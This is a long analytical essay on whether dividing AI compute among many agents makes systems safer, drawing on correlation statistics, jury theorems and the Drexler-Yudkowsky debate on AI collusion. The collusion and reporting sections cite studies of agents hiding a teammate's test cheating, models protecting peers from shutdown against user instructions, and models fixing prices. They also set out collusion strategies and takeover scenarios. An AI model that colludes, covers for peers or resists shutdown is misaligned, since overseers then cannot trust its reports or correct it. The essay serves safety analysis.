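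Other evidence favours small groups. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 5.5 found that performance improved most between one agent and ten. A hundred agents were well ahead of ten or 30 after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, while total token use rose with every agent added. Token use doesn't show how good the applications were, so a larger team might still build a better one.

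Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard University found a different kind of limit in a game where each agent sees only part of a national flag and guesses the country. The Croatian trade magazine Mreža describes the game in *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can there be too many AI agents?"). The agents exchange guesses until at least 85% of them agree for three consecutive rounds or they run out of steps. Groups of about 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into opposing camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses.

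The best number of members would probably be different in another game or under another rule for agreement. But the result shows that adding members can make a group worse even when each one brings new evidence. It also shows a disadvantage of dividing information, since a single agent that saw the whole flag would not need to combine guesses.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most striking claim about what large groups can do came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents, working at the same time for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize each.

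Brown gave most of the credit to the model the agents were running, which OpenAI had not released. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because running so many agents is very expensive.

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how efficiently such groups divide their work. He uses a measure from economics in which n agents do the work of n^λ agents who never get in one another's way. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and if it is 0, extra agents add nothing. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to economists' estimates for human teams. In that range, ten agents do the work of three to five. If the same range applied to OpenAI's 10,000 agents, they would have done the work of 100 to 630, and a single agent would have needed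 one to six years to do what they did in 88 hours. Ord didn't make this estimate for the Navier–Stokes run, and it assumes that one agent could keep working productively for years.

On this view, the group did years of work in days, which is valuable but doesn't make the agents any more intelligent. A paper from the same month by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that groups may sometimes do more than save time. They found that teams scored higher than single agents on certain tests even when the single agent had plenty of time, and that one of the tasks was finished only by a team. Understanding AI adds that the teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. It isn't yet clear how far the result extends beyond a few examples.

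OpenAI's result is weak evidence for dividing a training budget. All 10,000 agents ran an exceptionally capable model, and running them cost far more than running one. To show that many weaker systems can replace a strong one, OpenAI would need to have solved the problem with smaller models that together cost no more to train and run than the strong one.

### Diverse groups and difficult problems

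Naam's evidence comes mostly from groups whose members are alike. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that the benefit comes from groups whose members think differently, and that such groups, rather than single brilliant minds, produce most intellectual breakthroughs. They give three reasons.

The first is that a diverse group searches more widely. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, whose theoretical tools differed from hers, used those constraints to work out the double helix. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, which gives conditions under which a diverse group outperforms a group of the best individual problem-solvers.

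A diverse group is also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most doctors believed that stomach acid caused ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on bacteria anyway, and in 1984 two of them published evidence that eventually proved decisive.

Finally, a group can be both careful and bold because its members can divide these roles. A single researcher who avoids mistakes tends to miss unlikely ideas, and one who pursues such ideas is often wrong.

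Copies of one model offer few of these benefits. If the model knows nothing about a chemical reaction, a copy told to criticise the others' work will probably know nothing about it either. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that different instructions, or more randomness in word choice, can make copies explore different ideas, but they expect the deepest differences to come from members with different training data or designs. These members are also the least likely to share a fault, so in this respect the developer can pursue capability and safety together.

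However, their examples are all of human scientists, who are roughly equal in intelligence and much more intelligent than any other animal. A large flock of chickens has more brain tissue than a mathematician, but no flock would have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Hong and Page's theorem has a similar limit because it assumes that wherever one member of the pool gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on that solution. Diversity doesn't help if the next step is beyond every member.

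How much a larger group helps depends on each member's chance of solving the problem. If each member has an independent 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will solve it. If each has a 0.1% chance, a group of ten has only a 1% chance, although a group of 10,000 would almost certainly succeed. If each member's chance is zero, so is the group's, whatever its size. The group must also be able to recognise the correct answer when one member finds it, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and harder for a business plan.

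Splitting a problem into easier parts can help, as it did in financial analysis, but some problems can't be split. For example, ten hotel workers might each notice one odd thing about a guest, and only someone who heard all ten accounts would realise there had been a crime. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) makes the broader objection that humans often become more foolish together as well as wiser, which people overlook when they expect AI agents to become wiser together because humans do.

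Singer and Garzino Demo give developers who have already decided to use several models a good reason to make those models different from each other. But they don't show that ten different small models would solve the problems that one large model can.

### A dilemma for the developer

If the members can recover the lost capability by working together, they may also recover the ability to do great harm. If they can't, the developer has given up the large system's most valuable work, and a single small model would be just as capable as the group at a tenth of the training cost. The other nine would only do more of the work that one member can already do, or allow the members to check one another.

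Testing agents one at a time can underestimate what they could do as a group. General intelligence might first appear in a group of agents that each lack it, and tests of the individual agents would then underestimate the group. Such tests would also have underestimated the hundreds of OpenAI's agents that organised themselves to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

A developer may be able to avoid part of the dilemma, because a group recovers some abilities better than others. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams gained most on tasks where members could work on separate parts and lost most on tasks where each step depended on the last. If harmful tasks follow the same pattern, dividing the compute would give little protection against a search for weaknesses in thousands of computer systems, because the group can easily split up that work. It would give more protection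 against a long deception in which every move depends on the victim's response to the last one. The group would still be good at research that splits into parts, but it would be bad at long, connected projects, including some that the developer wants done.

Members might also manage to work together on approved tasks but not on harmful ones. The developer can organise approved work openly, and every member has been trained to take part. Colluding members would have to find one another and avoid being reported. That may be difficult if they have different faults, in which case the group would regain more of the lost capability for useful work than for harm. Collusion would be much easier for copies that share a harmful aim.

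Naam, who expects little extra intelligence from large groups, also believes that many competing AIs are safer than a few under tight control. The two views are compatible, since a group that gains little intelligence from its size also gains little power to do harm. But in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) he says he would reconsider his preference if he believed that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction. For a developer with a fixed budget, the number of AIs therefore matters less than whether each one is weak enough to be safe alone.

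## Calculating the gain in safety

The second premise of the argument for dividing the compute is that the members have different faults, so they don't all go wrong together. How much safety this adds depends on how often their faults coincide and on how many misaligned members it takes to do great harm.

### Ten members with independent faults

Suppose each of ten members has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and one large system would have the same 10% chance. If the members' faults are independent, the chance that exactly k of the ten are misaligned is

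P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of ten. The chance that none is misaligned is 0.9^10, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one is. A misaligned majority means six or more. There are 210 ways to pick six, so P(6) = 210 × 0.000001 × 0.6561, or 0.0138%. Adding P(7) to P(10) brings the total to about 0.015%, or one in 6,800.

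With the group, the developer is therefore 6.5 times as likely to have a misaligned AI somewhere. But a misaligned majority is about 680 times less likely than a misaligned large system. If one bad member can do the harm by itself, perhaps because every member can order materials from a laboratory without approval, dividing the compute has made things worse. If every important action needs six votes, it has made them far better. In between, there is a 26% chance that two or more are misaligned and a 7% chance that three or more are. So the group is safer only if great harm takes at least three misaligned members. (This assumes that a misaligned large system always succeeds. If it often fails, the group has to do better still.)

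### Numbers favour the likelier outcome

The mathematics is the same as in the first jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors' errors are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and a huge one is almost certain to.

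If each juror is more likely to be wrong, however, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The same is true of misaligned members:

| Chance that each member is misaligned | Misaligned majority of 10 | Misaligned majority of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | Practically 0% |
| 40% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 63% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.8% | Practically 100% |

Adding members therefore makes the group safer only if each one is more likely to be aligned than not. A developer who believes the chance of misalignment is 40% when it is really 60% makes the group more dangerous with every member added.

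Condorcet's other assumption, independence, causes more trouble in practice. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. In a 2016 working paper also called *Jury Theorems*, they argue that jurors' independence and competence are in basic tension. This tension could arise because jurors who have all studied the same good evidence are more likely to be right, but will all be wrong together if the evidence is misleading.

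### Adding a common cause

Suppose now that half of each member's 10% risk comes from a common cause, such as a flaw in training data that all ten share. There is a 5% chance that the flaw makes all of them misaligned. In the other 95% of cases, each has its own independent chance q of being misaligned. For each member's total risk to stay at 10%,

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

With q at 5.3%, the chance of six or more independent failures is only 0.0000037. The chance of a misaligned majority is therefore

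0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0000037 ≈ 5.0%

This is about 340 times the figure for independent faults, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause, a risk that adding members does not reduce. Even if only a tenth of the risk were shared, the chance of a misaligned majority would be 1%, or 68 times the figure for independent faults.

The next table gives the results for different numbers of misaligned members. In the last column, the members are copies, and all the risk is shared.

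| Misaligned members | Independent faults | Half the risk shared | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 10% |
| At least 6 | 0.015% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the top row, the group is safer when its members tend to be misaligned together, because the misaligned members are then concentrated in fewer groups. A developer who thinks that one bad member could cause a catastrophe should therefore prefer members that are alike, or a single system. Members with different faults make the group safer only when it takes several of them to cause harm.

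Statisticians summarise shared risk with a *correlation*, written ρ, which is 0 if two members' faults are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When half the risk is shared, ρ is 0.47, and ten members are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding more members never raises the equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is 2.1. The formula measures how much the number of bad members varies from group to group, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of a misaligned majority.

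### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's wing flaps and some Swedish railway signals relied on pairs of separately written programs.

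*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

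Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student forgot that the middle point could be any of the three. The students had not copied from one another. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence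 assumption predicts, not that it was useless, and they warned that other programs might give different results.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They had 23 models, run in five agent systems, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake in geometry. Where the specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

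Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. The worst case improved most, from 10,469 failures for a single program to 419 for a group of three. Two good programs could outvote a bad one, but voting failed when two of the three shared a fault.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

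*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
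|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even when their makers and designs were different. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead otherwise unrelated models. Shared errors weaken a majority vote whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

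Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they do so on 91%, they have gone half of the remaining distance to complete agreement, which a simple form of the measure scores as 0.5:

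(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Less capable systems should make somewhat less similar mistakes than frontier models do, which favours dividing a training budget. But a developer who trains all ten systems will probably use the same data and methods for each, which tends to make their mistakes more similar.

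Shared mistakes may also make members worse at judging one another's work. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

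### What the correlations would mean for a group

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compared copies of one model with different models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether a claim was supported, a mathematical solution was correct, a program was free of faults, or an answer was true. Repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three runs was hardly better than a single run. Among freely available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

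Li and Hai also derive a limit on what voting can achieve. If each voter is right with probability p, and p is more than one half, the chance that the majority of a very large group is wrong is

ε = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. Li and Hai measure ρ on an underlying scale of judgement, so it isn't quite the same quantity as the ρ in the formula for N_eff.

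If misalignment were shared in the way that wrong answers are, this formula would apply to members with a 90% chance of being aligned:

| Correlation | Chance of a misaligned majority in a very large group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 8.8% |

At 0.6, the average for different families, the group's risk is about half that of one system. This is close to the earlier result for a common cause that accounts for half the risk. Choosing members from different families is therefore still worthwhile, but independent faults would have reduced the risk by a factor of 680.

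*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a similar correlation, 0.591, when small models make rough numerical estimates, so a team of 30 different models is worth only about 1.65 independent ones. The study also finds that one model's repeated answers scatter independently around its own average. Pooling them removes the scatter but can't correct the average if it's wrong, which is why copies do so badly.

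### From shared mistakes to shared aims

All these studies measured wrong answers, and systems may share misaligned aims more or less often than wrong answers. They might share them more often because aims depend heavily on how developers train a model, and the members of a group probably go through the same training. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues more generally that whether the first advanced AI is aligned will be highly correlated with whether those built after it are. But chance events in training could misalign one member and not the others, and later training for a particular job could change a single member's aims.

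Misaligned members might also want different things. If six of ten are misaligned and each has a different aim, there may be no plan that all six would vote for. In that case, the figures for a misaligned majority overstate the danger, unless the six find a bargain that suits them all.

A developer can't settle the matter by testing one group. To be 95% confident that a misaligned majority occurs in at most 0.015% of groups, the developer would need to train about 20,000 groups and find no such majority in any. NASA's Butler and Finelli similarly concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming separately written programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. The developer can more realistically look for shared causes, such as common data, and remove them.

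### How strong the others must be

The number of misaligned members that can do great harm also depends on how well the rest can stop them. *“Redundant” AI alignment* models this. Each of n AIs has a capability that varies at random, and an AI with capability x goes out of control with probability p(x). The others shut it down if their combined strength, C, is greater than x. If they fail, the result is a catastrophe. The model has four cases, of which each is more general than the last, apart from the second:

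| Case | Strength of the other AIs, C |
|---|---|
| 1. No cooperation | The capability of the strongest one |
| 2. Perfect cooperation | The sum of their capabilities |
| 3. Costly cooperation | M^(−c) times the sum for the M strongest, with M chosen to make the result as large as possible |
| 4. Unequal contest | a times the strength in Case 3 |

In Case 1, only the most capable AI can escape, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that this one goes out of control. Adding AIs doesn't reduce that chance. If more capable AIs are more likely to go out of control, adding AIs increases it, because the best of 100 is probably more capable than the best of ten. In Case 2, adding AIs nearly always helps.

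Case 3 covers everything between the two. Once the cost of cooperation, c, reaches 1, the AIs do best by not cooperating at all. In case 4, escaping may be easier than catching, for instance because a rogue AI can hide its intentions until the best moment. The pursuers then have a handicap, a, of less than 1.

In the model, if one of ten equal members goes rogue, the other nine catch it if a × 9^(1−c) is greater than 1. The post's central guess for a is about 0.37, so the pursuers need 2.7 times the rogue's strength. The nine have that much if c is below about 0.54, so they would succeed even if they were moderately inefficient, but not if they were very inefficient. With a at 0.37 and perfect cooperation on both sides, three misaligned members acting together would defeat the other seven.

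The post then covers many combinations of values in which an AI has, on average, a 5% chance of going out of control. While the AIs' capabilities are still fairly similar, the chance of catastrophe is very probably 15% or less with ten AIs and 1% or less with 200. The post predicts that capabilities will grow by multiplication, with each improvement building on the last, so the gaps between AIs will widen over time. In its later scenario, the best of ten AIs would typically be about a hundred times as capable as the median one, and a chance of catastrophe above 10% is quite likely even with 200 AIs.

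Members with equal shares of the compute start in a better position than members do even in the post's early scenario, but they lose this advantage if one of them improves faster than the rest or takes over the others' computers.

A reader objected that p probably rises with capability, at least while humans still supervise the AIs, because a more capable AI considers more actions, including ways of manipulating its supervisor, and is better at finding them. The reader also pointed out that the model describes a world where many superhuman AIs run unsupervised and disaster hasn't struck, so people must already have aligned them very well. The post's author agreed that the model is about extra protection once alignment is mostly solved, and suggested assuming that p rises, to prepare for the worst.

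The post acknowledges that rogue AIs might help one another and that the AIs' capabilities might be related. Its formula for C also wrongly counts every other AI as a pursuer, even a misaligned one. If a strong common cause made AIs misaligned together, many of those pursuers would be unavailable when an AI went rogue.

### If most AIs are misaligned

In these examples, each AI has usually been more likely to be aligned than not. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the opposite case in a draft paper on the *polarity problem*, the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. They suppose that each new AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned. People could then end up with either a single AI that has this chance of being aligned or a large population in which 10% are aligned.

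Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the population, because some of its members would be on humanity's side. Even if most were not, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. They acknowledge that AIs might fight long wars in which humans die as bystanders, and that a single AI could be safer if such wars are likely enough.

With ten AIs, the earlier probabilities apply in reverse, so there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned but only a 0.015% chance that most are. Ten AIs are therefore safer than one if a few aligned AIs are enough to protect humanity, but much less safe if a majority must be aligned.

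*Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy*, a forum post, suggests that a few aligned AIs might be enough because they would all work toward the same goals, while the misaligned ones would have many different goals. It includes an exercise in which readers rank a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned against mixtures of 1 aligned and 9 misaligned AIs, 10 and 90, and 1,000 and 9,000.

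One reader replied that many people who say "10%" mean a 10% chance that a given way of building AI produces aligned systems, rather than such a mixture. If so, either every AI built that way will be aligned or none will, and having more of them makes no difference. Another reader gave humanity almost a 10% chance of surviving with the single AI and practically none with any of the mixtures. A third feared war between the AIs, in which misaligned ones might torture people to blackmail the aligned ones.

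The first reply to the thought experiment is that a large population settles at 10% aligned only if the AIs' chances are independent. In practice, the 10% probably reflects both doubt about the training method and bad luck in particular training runs. Giving these two interpretations equal weight puts the chance of at least one aligned AI among ten at 38% and the chance of an aligned majority at 5%. A single AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, so the group would still be the better choice if one aligned AI were enough to protect humanity.

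The group must also last. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first AI to become powerful eliminates the others if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how much later the second AI starts. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence three. If the second AI starts 15 days late, it is ready on day 18 and survives. If an attack takes only six days and the lag is 60, the first AI has won before the second one starts.

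If the members of a group all start together, the lag is zero and the result depends only on whether attacking is quicker than defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacking is often quicker in computer security when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs to find one weakness and the defender must already have found the same one. With more investment, the defender may find nearly all the weaknesses. If one member eliminates the others, humanity's safety depends on whether that member is aligned, as it would if there had been a single system from the start.

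## Judging whether the members would restrain one another

The third premise is that when one member goes wrong, the others notice and stop it. The earlier estimate of whether nine members could catch a tenth assumed that all nine would try. But a member might gain more by joining a rogue than by stopping it, so the premise also depends on the members' incentives.

### Why collusion might be hard

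Eric Drexler, who proposed Comprehensive AI Services, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can get trustworthy work from AIs they don't trust individually, as long as the AIs can't easily collude. He lists six conditions that affect how easy it is:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Few | Many |
| Effect of a refusal | The plan works anyway | The plan fails |
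| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Any member can reach any other | Only a few narrow channels exist |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Every member has it | Members lack it |

Drexler says that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. They will want several different systems to propose answers, since any one may be wrong. They will also want different critics to check the answers, and any one critic could expose a deception. Designers will often give a fixed model one problem at a time, so it won't remember earlier dealings with the others. Drexler calls the arguments that advanced AIs will inevitably collude "ill-founded".

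Drexler claims that some arrangements would prevent collusion, even if many others would fail. When a reader objected that copies have no reason to betray one another, he agreed that copies might support one another's deceptions. For some purposes, he said, designers should count any number of copies as one source of information, and a critic should not be a copy of the system it criticises.

Dividing the compute meets only the first of the six conditions. The developer has to arrange the other five, and limits on communication and memory also make it harder for members to work together on approved tasks.

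### What cleverer minds might agree on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Drexler with the case of 20 AIs much smarter than people. If all 20 would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect that people could stop them from cooperating. Each AI could work out how the others were likely to behave and cooperate with those that would cooperate in return. People couldn't take part in the bargain because they can't predict the AIs nearly as well.

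AIs with different aims might still cooperate against people. Suppose two AIs each want to use the whole universe for a different purpose, and people will switch both off unless they act together. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for the universe, each has a 50% chance of getting what it wants instead of none. An AI would refuse only if it would rather be switched off than risk the other winning, which requires their aims to be almost exactly opposed.

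Another participant answered that such an alliance would last only until one AI could defeat the other, and that either might ally with people instead. The alliance might still last long enough to remove people from power.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more vivid version in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest.

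Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is greatest when people use AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence that serves humanity. If the work succeeds, any misaligned AI that helped will lose its last chance to take control. They compare this to children asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. As the ritual nears its end, the sociopaths have a strong reason to look for a way to cooperate with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a developer can find AIs clever enough to see through the others' tricks but not clever enough to be a threat themselves.

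Drexler and Yudkowsky agree that AIs with different aims could sometimes gain by colluding. They disagree about whether a designer can stop the AIs from reaching or keeping an agreement. Drexler thinks a designer can do this by limiting the AIs' communication, knowledge and memory. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently intelligent AIs would find a way around the limits, perhaps one that no human had thought of.

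Drexler's position is stronger for less capable members, because they are worse at predicting one another and at checking whether a promise is sincere. Yudkowsky accepts that developers might get relatively weak AIs not to cooperate, but asks how people could use them to stop a stronger one from destroying the world six months later. A group of weak members might be safe in itself and still leave people exposed to someone else's large system. Drexler answers that AIs with limited abilities can still excel at engineering design, planning and testing defences, and that people could use them to build strong defences before more dangerous systems exist.

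Yudkowsky also objects to having even weak AIs police one another, because they would have to think about other minds and about deception, which he would rather an AI never learned to do. He would prefer a single AI that thinks only about one engineering problem, though he doesn't expect that to be safe either.

### A game of joining and reporting

A simple game shows what the disagreement depends on. One member considers proposing a forbidden plan that needs m other members. Each member it asks either joins or reports the plan to the developer, and a single report stops it. If everyone joins, the plan succeeds with probability s. Each participant gains 10 points if the plan succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, because the developer then shuts the participants down. Doing nothing earns 0.

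If each member reports with probability r, independently of the others, the plan's chance of success is

p = s(1 − r)^m

The proposer can expect 10p − 10(1 − p) points, or 20p − 10, so it gains by proposing only if p is above 50%. With s at 90%, the chances of success are:

| Chance that each member reports | 1 other needed | 3 others | 5 others | 9 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 87% | 86% | 82% |
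| 10% | 81% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 30% | 63% | 31% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

If each member has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, the proposer can reasonably risk asking up to five others, but at 30% it can risk asking only one. The limit also depends on s, the plan's own chance of success. If s falls from 90% to 60%, asking even two others becomes too risky at a 10% chance of reporting.

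These results depend on how many members the plan needs, which may have little to do with the group's size. Suppose a plan takes 40% of the group's total strength. In a group of ten, the proposer needs three others. If the developer divides the same compute among 20 members instead, the proposer needs seven others. If each member has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, the odds of success fall from 66% to 43%, too low to be worth the risk. But if any four members are enough whatever the group's size, adding members only gives the proposer more candidates to choose from.

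So far r has been a fixed number, but a member that cares only about points will choose whichever option is worth more. Suppose it expects everyone else to join. If they do, the plan has a 90% chance of working and joining is worth 8 points (20 × 0.9 − 10), so the developer has to offer more than 8 points for a report. If the member instead expects someone else to report, it expects to lose 10 points by joining, and even a tiny reward is enough.

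With any reward between 0 and 8, it is therefore stable for all the members to join or for all of them to report, since each does what it expects the others to do. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent AIs to settle on joining, because they can predict one another. Drexler wants to keep them too uncertain about one another to settle on it. A smaller reward is also enough when the members are weaker. At s = 60%, for example, joining is worth at most 2 points.

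Governments use this uncertainty against companies that fix prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes leniency programmes, which typically offer full immunity or a much smaller fine to the first member of a cartel to confess with evidence. In the United States, the first company to confess avoids criminal prosecution. Each company therefore has to worry that another will confess first.

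Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest point is that the prize could be much larger. If success is worth 1,000 points instead of 10 and failure still loses 10, joining a plan with a 90% chance of success is worth 899, which may be more than any developer can offer. The proposer gains by going ahead whenever the chance of success is above 1%. Even if each AI it asks has a 30% chance of reporting it, the proposer can ask up to 12 others and still expect to gain. If an AI's aims are modest enough that ruling the world would add little, the prize is smaller and the original numbers may be more accurate.

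Members that report out of honesty, whatever the reward, change the result much more. Suppose nine members in ten are aligned and always report, and the proposer can't tell which ones they are. Then r is at least 90%. If the plan needs three others, its chance of success is 0.1%, too low to be worth trying even for the prize of 1,000. If it needs only one other, the chance is 9%, and the proposer gains by trying.

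In a group of copies, by contrast, a misaligned member risks little by asking the others to collude. It may not need to ask, since copies in the same situation tend to act alike.

### Whether models report or protect one another

The game's most important number is the chance that a member reports. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) measured something close to it in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They gave teams of AI agents programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written instructions, so honest work could not pass all five. In 140 of the 420 teams, the researchers scripted one teammate to announce that it had cheated by putting the expected answer into its program. The other three agents, all running the same model, later wrote reports to the user.

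Two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their reports. The other five models mentioned it in at most 20%, though one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the teammate's message and so had nothing to report. Telling teams that a human auditor would review their chat made no reliable difference: 31% of agents on those teams reported the cheating, compared with 29% of agents on the other teams.

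In the game, a plan that needs one other member has a 9% chance of success if each member reports 90% of the time, and 81% if each reports 10% of the time. The choice of model could therefore matter more than the number of members. The Claude models also never cheated, while all the others usually did, so the agents least likely to report a cheating teammate were mostly ones that cheated too. However, the experiment offered no reward for reporting or for keeping quiet, and cheating on one test is much less serious than plotting against the developer.

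Models may also protect one another. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models in situations where another AI faced shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect it, against the user's instructions, and in one version of the test this happened 99% of the time. They did so more often when the other AI had cooperated with them, but still did so when it had been uncooperative. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the instructions did not mention protecting anyone. The models inferred their relationship with the other AI from documents.

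*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the main result. It also found no significant difference in how strongly the models protected an AI facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal. The behaviour therefore looks more like a general reluctance to let a colleague come to harm than solidarity among machines, but a member with this reluctance is still poorly suited to restraining the others.

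The replication also tested several sizes of Qwen3.5 and found that larger models generally protected their peers less, though the decline was uneven. If this is true of other models, dividing a training budget among several smaller models could produce members more inclined to protect one another. One model family is too little evidence to rely on, but a developer could run the same test on its own members.

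Potter and colleagues' eight models included two older Claude models, so the results for Claude appear to conflict. The newer versions may behave better, or models may readily report a teammate's cheating but hesitate when a report would get the teammate shut down. A developer needs to know what members do when a shutdown would follow, since a report of serious misconduct would normally lead to one.

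### Price-fixing between models

Companies that let AI models set their prices provide a test of whether collusion is harder among models that are more numerous and more varied. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

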